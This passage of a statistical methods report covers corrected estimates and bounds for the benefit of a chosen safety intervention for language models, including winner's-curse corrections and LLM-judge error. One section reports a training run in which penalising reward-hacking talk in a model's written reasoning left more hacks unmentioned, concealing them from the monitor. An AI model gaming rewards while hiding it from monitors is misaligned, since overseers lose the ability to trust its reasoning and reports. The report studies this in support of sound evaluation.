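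Without such a record, the developer can estimate the prior from the candidates themselves, which is called empirical Bayes. The average score estimates m, and the variance of the scores minus the average squared standard error estimates τ². Twenty scores are enough to estimate the average fairly well but not the spread. If the true spread is 2 points, the estimated spread will fall between 0 and 3.1 in 95% of comparisons. With m fixed at 2, the estimate for a recipe that scored 8 could be anywhere from 2 to 6.3. Intervals that treat the fitted spread as known are therefore too short.

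A normal prior also handles rare large effects badly. Suppose again that one recipe has a true effect of 8 points and the other nineteen have none. Empirical Bayes would typically estimate an average effect of 0.4 points and a spread of 1.8. If the good recipe scores exactly 8, its estimate shrinks to 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 6.4 that excludes the true effect. For a safety claim this error is cautious, but it could lead a developer to reject the one recipe that works.

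Mudd and colleagues at Meta deal with this by widening the prior for recipes that score far from the average, replacing τ² with ((x − m)² + τ²)/4. In the running example, this raises the estimate from 5 points to 6.3, and a score of 20 would shrink only to 19.2 instead of 11. The drawback is that lucky scores also shrink less, so 6.3 is too high if the normal prior was right.

The simulations show the same trade-off. Ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was correct, but it did worse than no correction when there were enough rare large effects. It also over-corrected when experiments had to succeed on two related measures and the analysis used only one. A team that selects interventions on both harmful answers and needless refusals could have this problem.

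They also compared the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage brought the estimates 12% closer to the repeat results on average, and their version brought them 21% closer. The intervals from all the methods, including the uncorrected one, had roughly the right coverage, so the comparison is stronger evidence that shrinkage improves estimates than that it improves intervals.

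### The Bayesian and the frequentist case

For a Bayesian, the lower bound of 2.7 points means that the true benefit exceeds 2.7 with 95% probability, given the scores and the prior. It doesn't matter to a Bayesian what would have happened if another recipe had won, because no other recipe did. Yekutieli quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who made this argument in 1994. A Bayesian would add that ignoring what is known about similar recipes means treating a benefit of 50 points as just as plausible as one of 2.

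A frequentist treats the twenty true benefits as fixed and asks how often the method is right for any given set of values. By this standard, the shrinkage bound can fail badly. If all twenty recipes are useless but the developer assumes an average benefit of 2 and a spread of 2, the shrinkage bound holds only 14% of the time, compared with 36% for the naive bound and 95% for the simultaneous bound.

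The Bayesian can reply that twenty useless recipes would score close to zero on average, so a prior fitted to the scores would not stay at 2. This fairly defends empirical Bayes, but it doesn't help a developer who fixed the prior in advance. Yekutieli points out a weakness in one common frequentist correction. It widens the intervals of selected effects without moving their centres, even though selection has pushed those centres too high.

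In the running example, the simultaneous lower bound is 2.4 points and the shrinkage bound is 2.7. Trusting the prior raises the bound by only 0.3 points, which hardly seems worth the risk in a safety argument. Shrinkage is more useful for the central estimate, which the simultaneous method doesn't correct. It therefore makes sense to report 5 points as the best estimate, along with the prior behind it, and to base the safety claim on the simultaneous bound.

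### Bootstrap bias correction

The bootstrap estimates the winner's luck by replaying the selection on resampled data.

1. Draw 430 prompts at random from the original 430, allowing repeats, and keep every recipe's results on each prompt drawn.
2. Find the recipe with the best score in this resample.
3. Subtract that recipe's original measured benefit from its benefit in the resample.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the winner's measured benefit.

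The bootstrap correction works well when one recipe is far ahead, but not when the leaders are nearly tied. It treats the original scores as the true ones, although they already differ by chance. If the twenty recipes are equally good, their scores still have a spread of about 2 points, so in the resamples some recipes start ahead and need less luck to win. With independent errors, the average correction is then 2.6 points, while the real overstatement is 3.7. Adding prompts doesn't fix this for exact ties, because the false differences between the recipes shrink at the same rate as the noise. The maximum of several averages has a kink where they are equal, and the ordinary bootstrap is only reliable for smooth functions.

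The usual remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m prompts each time instead of all n. The extra noise in a smaller resample outweighs the false differences, and multiplying the result by √(m/n) corrects the scale. Xu and colleagues set m to n^0.9, which is 234 prompts here, where n is 430. For twenty equal recipes, this raises the average correction to 3.0 points. A smaller m would come closer to 3.7 but would over-correct when one recipe really is better. For example, if one recipe is worth 8 points and the other nineteen are useless, setting m to n^0.45, or 15 prompts, would give a correction of more than 3 points, although the real overstatement is about a quarter of a point.

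Xu and colleagues know of no general way to choose m with a theoretical guarantee, but their choice did well in their own checks. In the split-half test of leaderboards described earlier, the correction reduced the average gap from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21.

### Which correction did best in simulations

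Berman and colleagues compared these methods. In their main simulations, they divided 20 to 100 participants equally between two treatments, drew outcomes from normal distributions, and repeated each setting 20,000 times. They varied the gap between the treatments from 0 to 1 in Cohen's d, which is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

They judged each method on seven criteria. Six were the bias, mean squared error and interval coverage for the winner's true value and for the best treatment's true value, and the seventh was regret. The table gives their recommendations. Its last row covers simulations based on data from Optimizely, a platform for online experiments.

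| Gap (Cohen's d) | Least bias | Lowest squared error | Best coverage | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage or bootstrap | Sample splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting for the winner's value, bootstrap for the best treatment's | Shrinkage, resampling or no correction, depending on the noise | Hybrid for the winner's value, empirical likelihood for the best treatment's | No correction |
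| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction |
| Optimizely-based | Cross-fitting, with shrinkage as good for the best treatment's value | Shrinkage | Empirical likelihood | No correction |

The paper is not entirely consistent about which method has the lowest squared error for an exact tie. It is shrinkage in the summary table but the bootstrap in the conclusion.

Converting the gaps into standard errors makes the table easier to apply to language models. With 100 participants, d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to gaps of about 1, 2.5 and 4 standard errors of the difference. In the running example, these gaps are 2.8, 7 and 11 points, so most comparisons between similar recipes belong in the first two rows.

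The Optimizely simulations most closely resemble a developer's problem. They had up to ten treatments with yes-or-no outcomes, and 82% of the treatments had no effect. With 5,700 visitors split ten ways, each success rate had a standard error of about 2 percentage points, the same as in the running example. Shrinkage had the lowest squared error when there were few treatments, and the bootstrap had the lowest when there were many.

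Cross-fitting has little bias, but its usual standard error is too small when treatments are nearly tied. If two treatments are equally good, a lucky result in one half of the data affects both the choice made from that half and the score given to the treatment chosen from the other half. Berman and colleagues show that this gives the two estimates a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32. The true standard error is 15% larger than the usual formula gives, and a 95% interval covers the true value only about 91% of the time in large samples.

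They found that the hybrid interval was more stable than the resampling methods. It was often wider than necessary, but its coverage was too low for small samples of yes-or-no outcomes.

### The empirical-likelihood interval

Berman and colleagues propose their own interval, based on empirical likelihood, which tests a possible value for an average by reweighting the observations until their weighted average equals that value. The value is less plausible the more unequal the weights have to be.

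The best treatment's value is θ if one treatment has a true value of θ and none has a higher one. For each θ, the method finds the reweighting that meets this condition with the least distortion, measured on a scale similar to a squared number of standard errors. It keeps every θ for which the distortion is below a cut-off. With two treatments, the cut-off for 95% confidence is 3.84 if one is clearly ahead and about 4.25 if they are tied. A preliminary test on the gap between their scores determines which cut-off to use.

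The interval assumes no particular distribution and needs no resampling, and its coverage stayed close to 95% in their simulations. But it has two drawbacks for a safety report.

It is an interval for the best candidate's benefit, which may differ from the adopted candidate's. Suppose only two recipes were tested and scored 8 and 7 points. In the large-sample approximation, the interval runs from 4.6 to 12.1, so its lower end is higher than the naive interval's 4.1. The second recipe's good score is further evidence that at least one of the two is good, but it doesn't show that the adopted recipe is.

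The coverage guarantee also applies only to exact ties and to gaps that stay fixed as the sample grows. It doesn't cover gaps that stay close to the size of the noise, so the interval isn't honest in the technical sense. The preliminary test also matters, and the paper sets its threshold at √(ln ln n) standard errors for two treatments and √(ln n) for more. With 430 prompts per recipe, a lead counts as a tie if it is below 3.8 points under the first rule and below 7.0 under the second.

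### Choosing a method

| Situation | What to report |
|---|---|
| A fresh test is affordable | The winner's score on unused prompts, with the usual interval |
| No fresh test, and a fixed list of candidates | A shrunken estimate with a hybrid or simultaneous lower bound |
| Candidates are probably nearly tied | A shrunken or cross-fitted estimate with a simultaneous lower bound |
| Earlier results shaped later candidates | A fresh test of the final winner |
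| Only a ranking is needed | Rank intervals or tiers, with no benefit figure |

A fresh test is the best choice whenever the developer can run one, because it needs no prior and no guess about how close the candidates are.

Without one, the developer has to choose between the hybrid and simultaneous bounds before seeing the scores. Twenty small variations on one recipe are likely to score similarly, which favours the simultaneous bound. If the list mixes very different ideas and one may be far better than the rest, the hybrid bound is the better choice. Skipping the correction when the winner is far ahead, as Berman and colleagues' results might suggest, gains little, because the hybrid bound is then only about 0.3 points below the naive one. Even if the reported estimate comes from cross-fitting, the choice should use all the prompts. With two candidates, choosing on only half of the prompts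 raises the largest possible average regret from about 0.5 points to 0.7.

Shrinkage is no more reliable than the corrected intervals after an open-ended adaptive search on the same prompts. The formula assumes that each score is unbiased for its own recipe, which isn't true if the recipe was designed around the failures on those prompts. The developer therefore still needs a fresh test. SIREN, from Zhang and colleagues, can evaluate a frozen shortlist on a separate pool, but it can't evaluate a single winner.

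For a ranking, Xu and colleagues use the same resamples to count how often each model takes each place. A model's rank interval is the range of places that contains at least 80% of its results. They build tiers from the top down, adding the next model as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one place. On SWE-bench Verified, the intervals of the two tied leaders both ran from first to sixth place. The top tier had more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they studied. Models in the same tier may still differ in quality, since the test may have had too few tasks to separate them.

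## When more data would not settle the effect: reporting bounds

The corrections so far all address random error, which shrinks as the developer adds test requests. Scoring the winner on 43,000 requests instead of 430 would cut its standard error from 2 points to 0.2. But if 5% of its responses can't be graded, a larger test only produces more ungraded responses, and the failure rate among them stays unknown. A judge that misses one kind of failure will also miss it in the larger test.

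*Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) shows how to report an effect that the data can't settle. Each person in a study receives only one of two treatments, so their outcome under the other is missing. Suppose 60% of people received the new treatment, and each person either failed or succeeded. The failure rate if everyone had received the new treatment could be anywhere in a range 40 percentage points wide, because 40% of those outcomes are missing. The failure rate if everyone had received the old treatment has a range 60 points wide. The range for the difference is then 100 points wide and always includes zero, however many people take part. To narrow it, the researcher has to assume something about the missing outcomes, for example that treatment was assigned at random.

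Economists call such an effect partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it only to a range. This range, called the identified set, contains every effect consistent with those data and the stated assumptions.

The difficulty here is knowing which responses are failures. Manski's original problem doesn't arise, because a developer can run both models on every prompt. The ranges below are calculated as if the scores of 30% and 22% were exact. A real report would need wider ranges to account for sampling error and the winner's curse.

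### Missing grades

Suppose the judge gives no verdict on 5% of the winner's responses, perhaps because they were cut off, and 22% of the rest are failures. The known failures then make up 0.95 × 22%, or 20.9%, of all responses. If all the ungraded responses are acceptable, the benefit is 30 − 20.9, or 9.1 points. If all of them are failures, the failure rate is 25.9% and the benefit is 4.1 points. The identified set therefore runs from 4.1 to 9.1 points.

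In general, if a share g of the responses is graded and a fraction f of those are failures, the failure rate lies between gf and gf + (1 − g). The width of this range is the ungraded share, and the range for the benefit is as wide as the two models' ranges combined. If 5% of the unchanged model's responses also lacked grades, the benefit could be anywhere from 2.6 to 12.6 points.

Many developers would drop the ungraded responses and report 8 points, which is correct only if those responses fail as often as the graded ones. That assumption is less likely to hold when the recipe was chosen from many. Suppose a recipe leaves the true failure rate at 30% but garbles some of the harmful answers, so that the judge can't grade failures amounting to 5% of all responses. Among the graded responses, 25 out of every 95 are failures, or 26.3%. The recipe appears to cut the failure rate by 3.7 points,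 so a developer who picks the top scorer is more likely to pick it.

Weaker assumptions give ranges in between. If judges mostly give up on difficult cases, the ungraded responses may fail at least as often as the graded ones. Under that assumption, the benefit is between 4.1 and 8 points. If the ungraded responses fail between 10% and 50% of the time, the benefit is between 6.6 and 8.6 points.

### Judge error

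A judge that always gives a verdict can still be wrong. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge reports a rate of

m = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

as long as s + c is greater than 1, which means that the judge flags failures more often than acceptable responses. The true benefit is this expression for the unchanged model minus the same expression for the winner, each with its own m, s and c.

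If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models, the formula simplifies to

(m₀ − m₁) / (s + c − 1)

where m₀ and m₁ are the reported rates before and after the intervention. With a sensitivity of 90% and no false alarms, a measured benefit of 8 points is really 8 / 0.9, or 8.9.

But the judge may miss more failures after the intervention, as in the earlier example where only the style of the responses changed. Suppose the judge reports failure rates of 30% for the unchanged model and 22% for the winner. It never raises a false alarm, but it misses 10% of the unchanged model's failures and between 10% and 30% of the winner's. The unchanged model's true failure rate is then 30 / 0.9, or 33.3%, and the winner's is between 22 / 0.9 and 22 / 0.7, or 24.4% and 31.4%. The benefit is therefore between 1.9 and 8.9 points, and it is 8.9 only if the judge misses the same share of both models'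 failures.

False alarms widen the range further. If the judge also flags between 0 and 5% of acceptable responses, and this rate may differ between the two models, the benefit could be from −2.0 to 13.3 points. The lower end occurs when the false-alarm rate is 5% for the unchanged model and zero for the winner. If the rate is unknown but the same for both models, the range narrows to 1.9 to 9.4 points. Showing that the judge's error rates are the same for both models can therefore be more useful than knowing what those rates are.

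### Asking several judges

Adding more judges may not narrow the bounds on a failure rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, studied panels of language models whose errors may depend on each other in any way. They show that without some limit on those errors, the panel's answers cannot rule out any failure rate. Even a unanimous panel might be reacting to something unrelated to the truth, such as a response's tone. Without such a limit, any method that always reports an interval and has 95% coverage must return "0% to 100%" at least 90% of the time. Assuming that failures attract at least as many flags as acceptable responses doesn't help, because the two could still attract equally many.

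The traditional solution is to assume that the judges err independently once the truth is given, which can make the failure rate fully recoverable from their pattern of agreement. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. They instead require a minimum sensitivity a and a minimum specificity b for each judge. A judge must flag at least a share a of the failures, so the reported rate m is at least ap. It can flag at most all the failures and a share 1 − b of everything else. Together these give

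(m + b − 1) / b ≤ p ≤ m / a

with the lower end set to zero if it would be negative, and the upper end to 100% if it would be higher.

Each judge gives its own range, and the true rate has to lie in all of them, even if the judges make the same mistakes. The table shows an invented example in which two judges assess the winner's responses, one that flags few responses and one that flags many.

| Judge | Share flagged | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Winner's failure rate |
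|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 20% | 60% | 99% | 19.2% to 33.3% |
| Eager | 28% | 95% | 85% | 15.3% to 29.5% |
| Both, kept separate | | | | 19.2% to 29.5% |
| Both, votes averaged | 24% | 77.5% | 92% | 17.4% to 31.0% |

If the unchanged model's true failure rate is known to be 30%, the benefit estimated from the judges' separate verdicts is between 0.5 and 10.8 percentage points. Averaging the votes widens the range to −1.0 to 12.6 points, so harm can no longer be ruled out. In an application to toxic text with three judges, Chen and colleagues found that keeping track of which judge gave each verdict roughly halved the width of the range. Developers should therefore save each judge's verdict, not only the vote count.

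Asking one judge repeatedly can also narrow the range if the developer keeps the full distribution of votes. Suppose the judge flags 10% of responses every time, 24% half the time, and the rest never. The average is again 22%. If real failures receive at least 70% of the votes on average, the simple formula allows a failure rate of up to 31.4%. But if the failures included all the always-flagged responses and more than 15% of all responses from the half-flagged group, their average would fall below 70%. The failure rate is therefore at most 25%.

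The same votes can also show that an assumption is false. If the developer also believes that acceptable responses receive at most 5% of the votes on average, no failure rate is consistent with the votes. At a failure rate of 25%, acceptable responses would average 6%, and at any lower rate they would average more, so at least one of the two beliefs about the judge must be wrong.

The developer can also have people check how reliable the panel is when its judges agree. If all the judges pass 74% of the winner's responses and at least 98% of those are acceptable, then at least 72.5% of all the winner's responses are acceptable, so its failure rate is at most 27.5%. But trying many such rules and reporting the one with the best bound reintroduces the winner's curse. Chen and colleagues recommend fixing the list of rules in advance and using human-checked limits that hold for all of them at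 once.

### Calibrating a judge with human labels

Limits on a judge's errors usually come from having people grade some of the same responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of responses graded by both people and a judge with a much larger set graded by the judge alone. The method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within limits set by the human-graded responses.

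Shen and colleagues' method produces a single estimate rather than an identified set. They accept some bias to reduce noise, and in their tests the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that lets the judge's reliability vary with its confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

By default, the limits on the judge's error rates are 75% intervals, which leave a one-in-four chance that an error rate lies outside them. That is sensible for routine monitoring but risky for a safety bound. Suppose people grade 100 of the chosen intervention's responses and find 25 failures, of which the judge caught 20. The 75% interval for the judge's sensitivity is about 68% to 87%, while an exact 95% interval is 59% to 93%.

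The method also assumes that both sets of responses come from the same model. Human labels on the unchanged model's responses therefore can't set the limits for the winner, whose failures may look different. If the developer has a budget for 200 labels, using all of them on the unchanged model leaves the 10% to 30% miss rate in the example just as uncertain.

### When an intervention hides the behaviour

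Human labels are less useful when people see the same misleading evidence as the judge. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high training score without doing the task as intended.

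Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that hacking-related wording in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the run. But the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The last two figures are shares of all hacks, so they don't show whether hacking became more or less common.

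The 61% measures a fall in wording that mentions hacks, which can differ from the fall in the number of hacks mentioned, because a model can mention a hack once instead of three times or discuss one that it never carries out. If the two falls were equal, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which 89 were openly mentioned, about 35 mentioned hacks would be left. Mentioned hacks were 63.6% of the total at the end, so the total would have fallen to about 54.

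Google also examined the solutions themselves and found that features associated with hacking rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion, there were 126 at the end, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. This measure is the better guide because it doesn't rely on what the model wrote about itself, although the features are still only a proxy for hacking. The total therefore probably rose while the monitored signal fell by more than half. Unmentioned hacks increased on either reading, by a factor of about 1.8 on the first and 4.1 on the second. They would have decreased only if the total had fallen by more than 69%.

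The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures show what can happen but not how large the effect usually is. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

If a monitor caught exactly the failures that a model mentions and raised no false alarms, its sensitivity would fall from 88.8% to 63.6% after the intervention. In the running example, the true failure rates would then be 30 / 0.888, or 33.8%, before the intervention and 22 / 0.636, or 34.6%, after it. An ordinary evaluation would show a benefit of 8 points even though the true failure rate had risen by about 0.8 points.

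Google's policy, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. A developer following that policy could still choose, from twenty recipes, the one that triggers a monitor least often. This applies much weaker pressure than training does, but it also favours models that hide their failures. Anthropic has repeatedly trained against its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can give a misleading picture of how well current models behave. The post adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on monitoring that reasoning, which limits the damage to its published claims.

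### Why selection favours a judge's mistakes

A fresh test removes the effect of lucky prompts from the winner's score, but not the judge's errors about that recipe. Suppose twenty recipes are equally good, and the judge's errors shift their measured benefits with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the evaluation noise. As in the earlier case with training seeds, the winner's measured benefit is then 5.3 points too high on average, and a fresh test with the same judge removes only half of the excess. The other 2.6 points come from the judge. With unlimited prompts, there would be no evaluation noise, and the developer would choose the recipe that the judge overrates most. The average overstatement would fall to 3.7 points, but all of it would come from the judge, up from 2.6.

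*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows how large this problem can become when a statistical model replaces the judge. The researchers simulated a resettlement agency that assigns refugees to 43 places. They trained a model on 33,000 past placements to predict who would find work where, then used a program to assign 1,000 new refugees in the way that maximised predicted employment. They made employment depend on the person and on the place but not on the combination, so with every place filled to capacity, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate.

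The model still predicted a gain of around 60% with the kind of algorithm used in an influential earlier study. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%, using similar methods. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimated gains of that size when there is no real gain, but it doesn't show that the published gains were false. After the researchers shared their criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates that didn't rely on predicted outcomes.

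Some published evaluations check their results with models retrained on resampled data. In the simulation, this check didn't reduce the bias for one type of model, left a large bias for a second, and removed most of the bias for a third, though not in other versions of the simulation. The retrained models still shared data with the original, so the experiment doesn't test a split with no shared data.

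A clean split can fail too, as a simple example from the paper shows. Suppose an outcome improves steadily with the dose of a treatment until 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero. A straight line through the origin fits almost perfectly, with a typical error of 6% of the best outcome. But using the line to choose a dose leads to the maximum, where it predicts 99.5% of the best outcome and the true outcome is zero. A line fitted to separate data would be the same, so checking against it would not reveal the error. High average accuracy does not prevent this, because the optimiser moves to the rare cases where the model is wrong.

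Of 55 *Management Science* papers that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement, 53 relied on predicted outcomes, and 35 of them used the same model to choose the decision and to predict its benefit. The usual corrections for the winner's curse remain valid for a fixed list of options with unbiased average scores. They therefore apply to the twenty recipes if the grading is unbiased, but they don't correct for a biased judge.

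Reporting the final score with a different judge helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. In the example with twenty equal recipes, if the second judge's errors are as large as the first's and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, 1.3 of the 2.6 points of false gain remain.

A more reliable remedy is to correct the judge with human grades on a random sample of the same model's responses. The developer subtracts the judge's failure rate on the sample from the human graders' rate and adds the difference to the judge's overall failure rate. Suppose people grade 150 of the winner's responses and find nine failures that the judge missed and no false alarms. This adds 6 points, so the winner's estimated failure rate rises from 22% to 28%. If the same exercise adds 3 points for the unchanged model, the estimated benefit is 5 points. If the human grades are right, the corrected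 estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, and its remaining error shrinks as people grade more responses. The refugee study recommends a similar combination of predicted and observed outcomes. Shen and colleagues discuss the correction for language models under the name prediction-powered inference.

### Checking the assumptions

The table shows how much each assumption narrows the range in the examples above, and how a developer could test it.

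| Assumption | Benefit without it, in points | Benefit with it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungraded responses fail as often as graded ones | 4.1 to 9.1 | 8.0 | People grade a random sample of the ungraded responses |
| The judge misses 10% of failures from both models | 1.9 to 8.9 | 8.9 | People read a random sample of the responses that the judge passed, from each model |
| The false-alarm rate is the same for both models | −2.0 to 13.3 | 1.9 to 9.4 | People read a random sample of the flagged responses, from each model |
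| Each judge on the panel has the stated minimum sensitivity and specificity | −70 to 30 | 0.5 to 10.8 | People grade a random sample of the winner's responses, and the developer scores each judge against them |
| The intervention didn't make failures harder to detect | −0.8 to 9.0 | 9.0 | Both models attempt tasks where a shortcut leaves a trace outside the written reasoning |

Some of these checks take little work. With 430 prompts, 5% is 21 or 22 responses, which a person could probably grade in a day. If a response can't be graded even by hand, the cautious choice is to count it as a failure, which gives the lower end of the range.

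To find out how many failures a judge misses, people have to read responses that it passed. Checking the flagged responses reveals only false alarms. The judge in the example passed 78% of the winner's responses. If it misses 10% of failures, about 3% of the passed responses are failures, and if it misses 30%, about 12% are. A sample of 200 passed responses would contain about 6 failures in the first case and 24 in the second, which is an easy difference to see. People make mistakes too, so two people should independently grade some of the same responses to measure how often they disagree.

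Hidden behaviour is the hardest to check. A developer can set programming tasks with extra tests that the model never sees, so that a solution written only to pass the visible tests fails the extra ones. The share of these shortcuts that the monitor catches estimates its sensitivity. But the estimate covers only shortcuts that somebody thought to make detectable, and the monitor may do worse on the rest.

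### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Bounds are sometimes too wide to guide a decision. With a panel of unrestricted judges, for example, the range is −70 to 30 points. Several modest uncertainties can also combine to make the bounds much wider. If the judge misses 10% to 30% of the winner's failures and also leaves 5% of its responses ungraded, the benefit lies between −1.5 and 10.1 points. It could therefore be negative, although it was clearly positive with either problem alone.

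Reporting a single number doesn't remove the uncertainty. In the judge-error example, reporting 8.9 points would depend entirely on the assumption that the intervention left the miss rate at 10%. Reporting the range of 1.9 to 8.9 lets readers decide whether to believe that assumption, which they may not know about if they see only 8.9.

A wide range can also be enough for some decisions. The range of 1.9 to 8.9 points supports the claim that the intervention helps, but not the claim that it helps by at least 4.5 points, which the safety argument in the earlier example requires. If the recipe is cheap and has no side effects, the weaker claim may be all the developer needs.

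When the range doesn't settle the decision, the developer can work backwards from the threshold. A benefit of at least 4.5 points requires the winner's true failure rate to be at most 28.8%, which holds as long as the judge misses no more than 24% of the winner's failures. For the benefit to disappear, the judge would have to miss 34% of them. These figures are often easier to discuss than the range, because people who have read the judge's verdicts may have a good idea of whether it misses a quarter of the failures. The developer can also test this directly on the responses that the judge passed, since the benefit reaches the threshold if failures make up less than about 9% of them.

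Finally, the width of the bounds shows what to work on next. In the running example, 10,000 more prompts would not narrow the 7-point range from judge error, but reading 200 of the responses that the judge passed could remove most of it.

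## Intervals for a chosen intervention whose effect is only bounded

The ranges for judge error did not account for noise in the measured failure rates, and the corrections for the winner's curse assumed that each candidate had a single measured benefit. A developer can easily face both problems at once, with only a noisy estimate of the range of benefits for each recipe. If the developer adopts the recipe whose range looks best, the reported interval has to allow for both the noise in that range and the way the recipe was chosen.

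### Choosing between ranges

Suppose three recipes have the estimated ranges below. Recipe A's answers look much like the unchanged model's, so people could work out fairly precisely how many of its failures the judges miss. Recipe C changes the style of the answers, and the judges might miss nearly half of its failures.

| Recipe | Estimated benefit, in points | Worst regret | Weighted mix, with three-quarters on the lower end |
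|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 4 | 9 | 3.25 |
| B | 2 to 8 | 10 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 to 12 | 8 | 3 |

The ranges overlap, so the data don't show which recipe is best. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) argues that people can still choose sensibly without assuming where in each range the truth lies. But they need a decision rule, and common rules lead to different choices here.

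- Under the best-worst-case rule, or maximin, the developer adopts the recipe with the highest lower end. This is A, which is worth at least 3 points.
- Under the smallest-worst-regret rule, or minimax regret, the developer limits how much benefit they could lose by adopting the wrong recipe. Adopting A could cost 9 points, if A is worth 3 and C is worth 12. Adopting C could cost only 8, if C is worth nothing and B is worth 8, so C wins.
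- Under a weighted mix, also called the Hurwicz rule, the developer averages the two ends with fixed weights. With three-quarters of the weight on the lower end, B wins. A would win if that weight were above 80%, and C if it were below two-thirds.
- A recipe is undominated if no other recipe's lower end is above its upper end. All three are undominated, so this rule leaves the choice open. It would exclude a fourth recipe with a range of −1 to 2.

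The regret calculation assumes that one recipe can be at the bottom of its range while another is at the top. If both ranges depend on the same unknown error rate, this may be impossible, in which case the true worst-case regrets are smaller.

The best-worst-case rule suits a safety report because the developer has to defend the lower end of the range. But the rule is very pessimistic. If the unchanged model is on the list with a benefit of zero, it ranks above a recipe with a range of −1 to 20, even though adopting that recipe could lose 1 point and rejecting it could forgo 20. The rule also doesn't account for thresholds. If the safety argument requires 4.5 points, as in the earlier example, A can't provide them, but B and C might. The developer would then do better to check the judges more carefully on B before adopting anything.

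All these rules treat the estimated ranges as exact. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes how the smallest-worst-regret rule changes when it also accounts for sampling noise, in a choice between one intervention and the status quo. When the ambiguity is small compared with the noise, the decision maker adopts the intervention whenever its measured effect is positive. With more ambiguity, the best rule is partly random, and with enough ambiguity it ignores the data. A developer who has to release one model probably won't want to choose at random, so there is good reason to narrow the range first.

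### Why the usual interval fails twice

A simple interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated lower bound to 1.96 standard errors above the estimated upper bound. It can cover the true effect less than 95% of the time, even for an intervention chosen in advance, because each bound is often the highest or lowest of several estimates.

Manski gives an example with three clinicians whose patients are assumed to have the same chance of survival. Taken separately, the clinicians' data put that chance between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. Only values from 0.5 to 0.6 fit all three ranges. This combined range runs from the highest of the three lower ends to the lowest of the three upper ends, so the first range has no effect on it, despite being the narrowest.

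Combining several judges works the same way. The highest of their estimated lower ends tends to be too high and the lowest of their estimated upper ends tends to be too low, so the combined range tends to be narrower than the true one. If two judges imply the same true lower end and their errors are independent, the higher of their two estimates is on average 0.56 standard errors too high.

Selection makes this worse. With three recipes and two judges, a developer using the best-worst-case rule reports the highest of six estimates. If all six estimate the same true value with independent errors, the reported lower end is 1.27 standard errors too high on average, and the usual 95% lower bound falls below the true value only 74% of the time.

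### A range with no selection

For a single range with no selection, the standard method comes from Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. They noticed that the true value can be close to only one end of a wide range, so an interval for it can miss on only one side. Each end therefore needs a margin of 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. When the range is very narrow, the interval can miss on both sides, and the coverage of this simple version falls towards 90%. Their remedy is to use a multiplier C that solves

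Φ(C + Δ/σ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Δ is the estimated width of the range and σ is the larger of the two ends' standard errors. C is 1.96 when the width is zero, 1.68 when the width is one standard error, and almost exactly 1.645 when the range is much wider.

This interval contains the true benefit 95% of the time, which is a weaker requirement than containing the whole range. A developer who reports only a lower bound doesn't have to choose between the two requirements, because a bound below the lower end of the range is below every value in it.

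*Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) still calls the Imbens–Manski interval a standard tool, but the interval has limits even without selection. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's most general result implicitly assumes an unusually precise estimate of the range's width, and offered alternatives that don't. Such intervals also need well-behaved estimates of both ends of the range. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) considers such estimates unlikely when the ends come from intersecting several ranges, as they do with several judges.

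### Han and McCloskey's method

*Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (Han and McCloskey, 2026) corrects jointly for the noise in the ends of each range and for the selection of the intervention. It extends the methods of Andrews and colleagues, and its conditional interval is identical to theirs when every range is a single point. The method works as follows for a lower bound under the best-worst-case rule.

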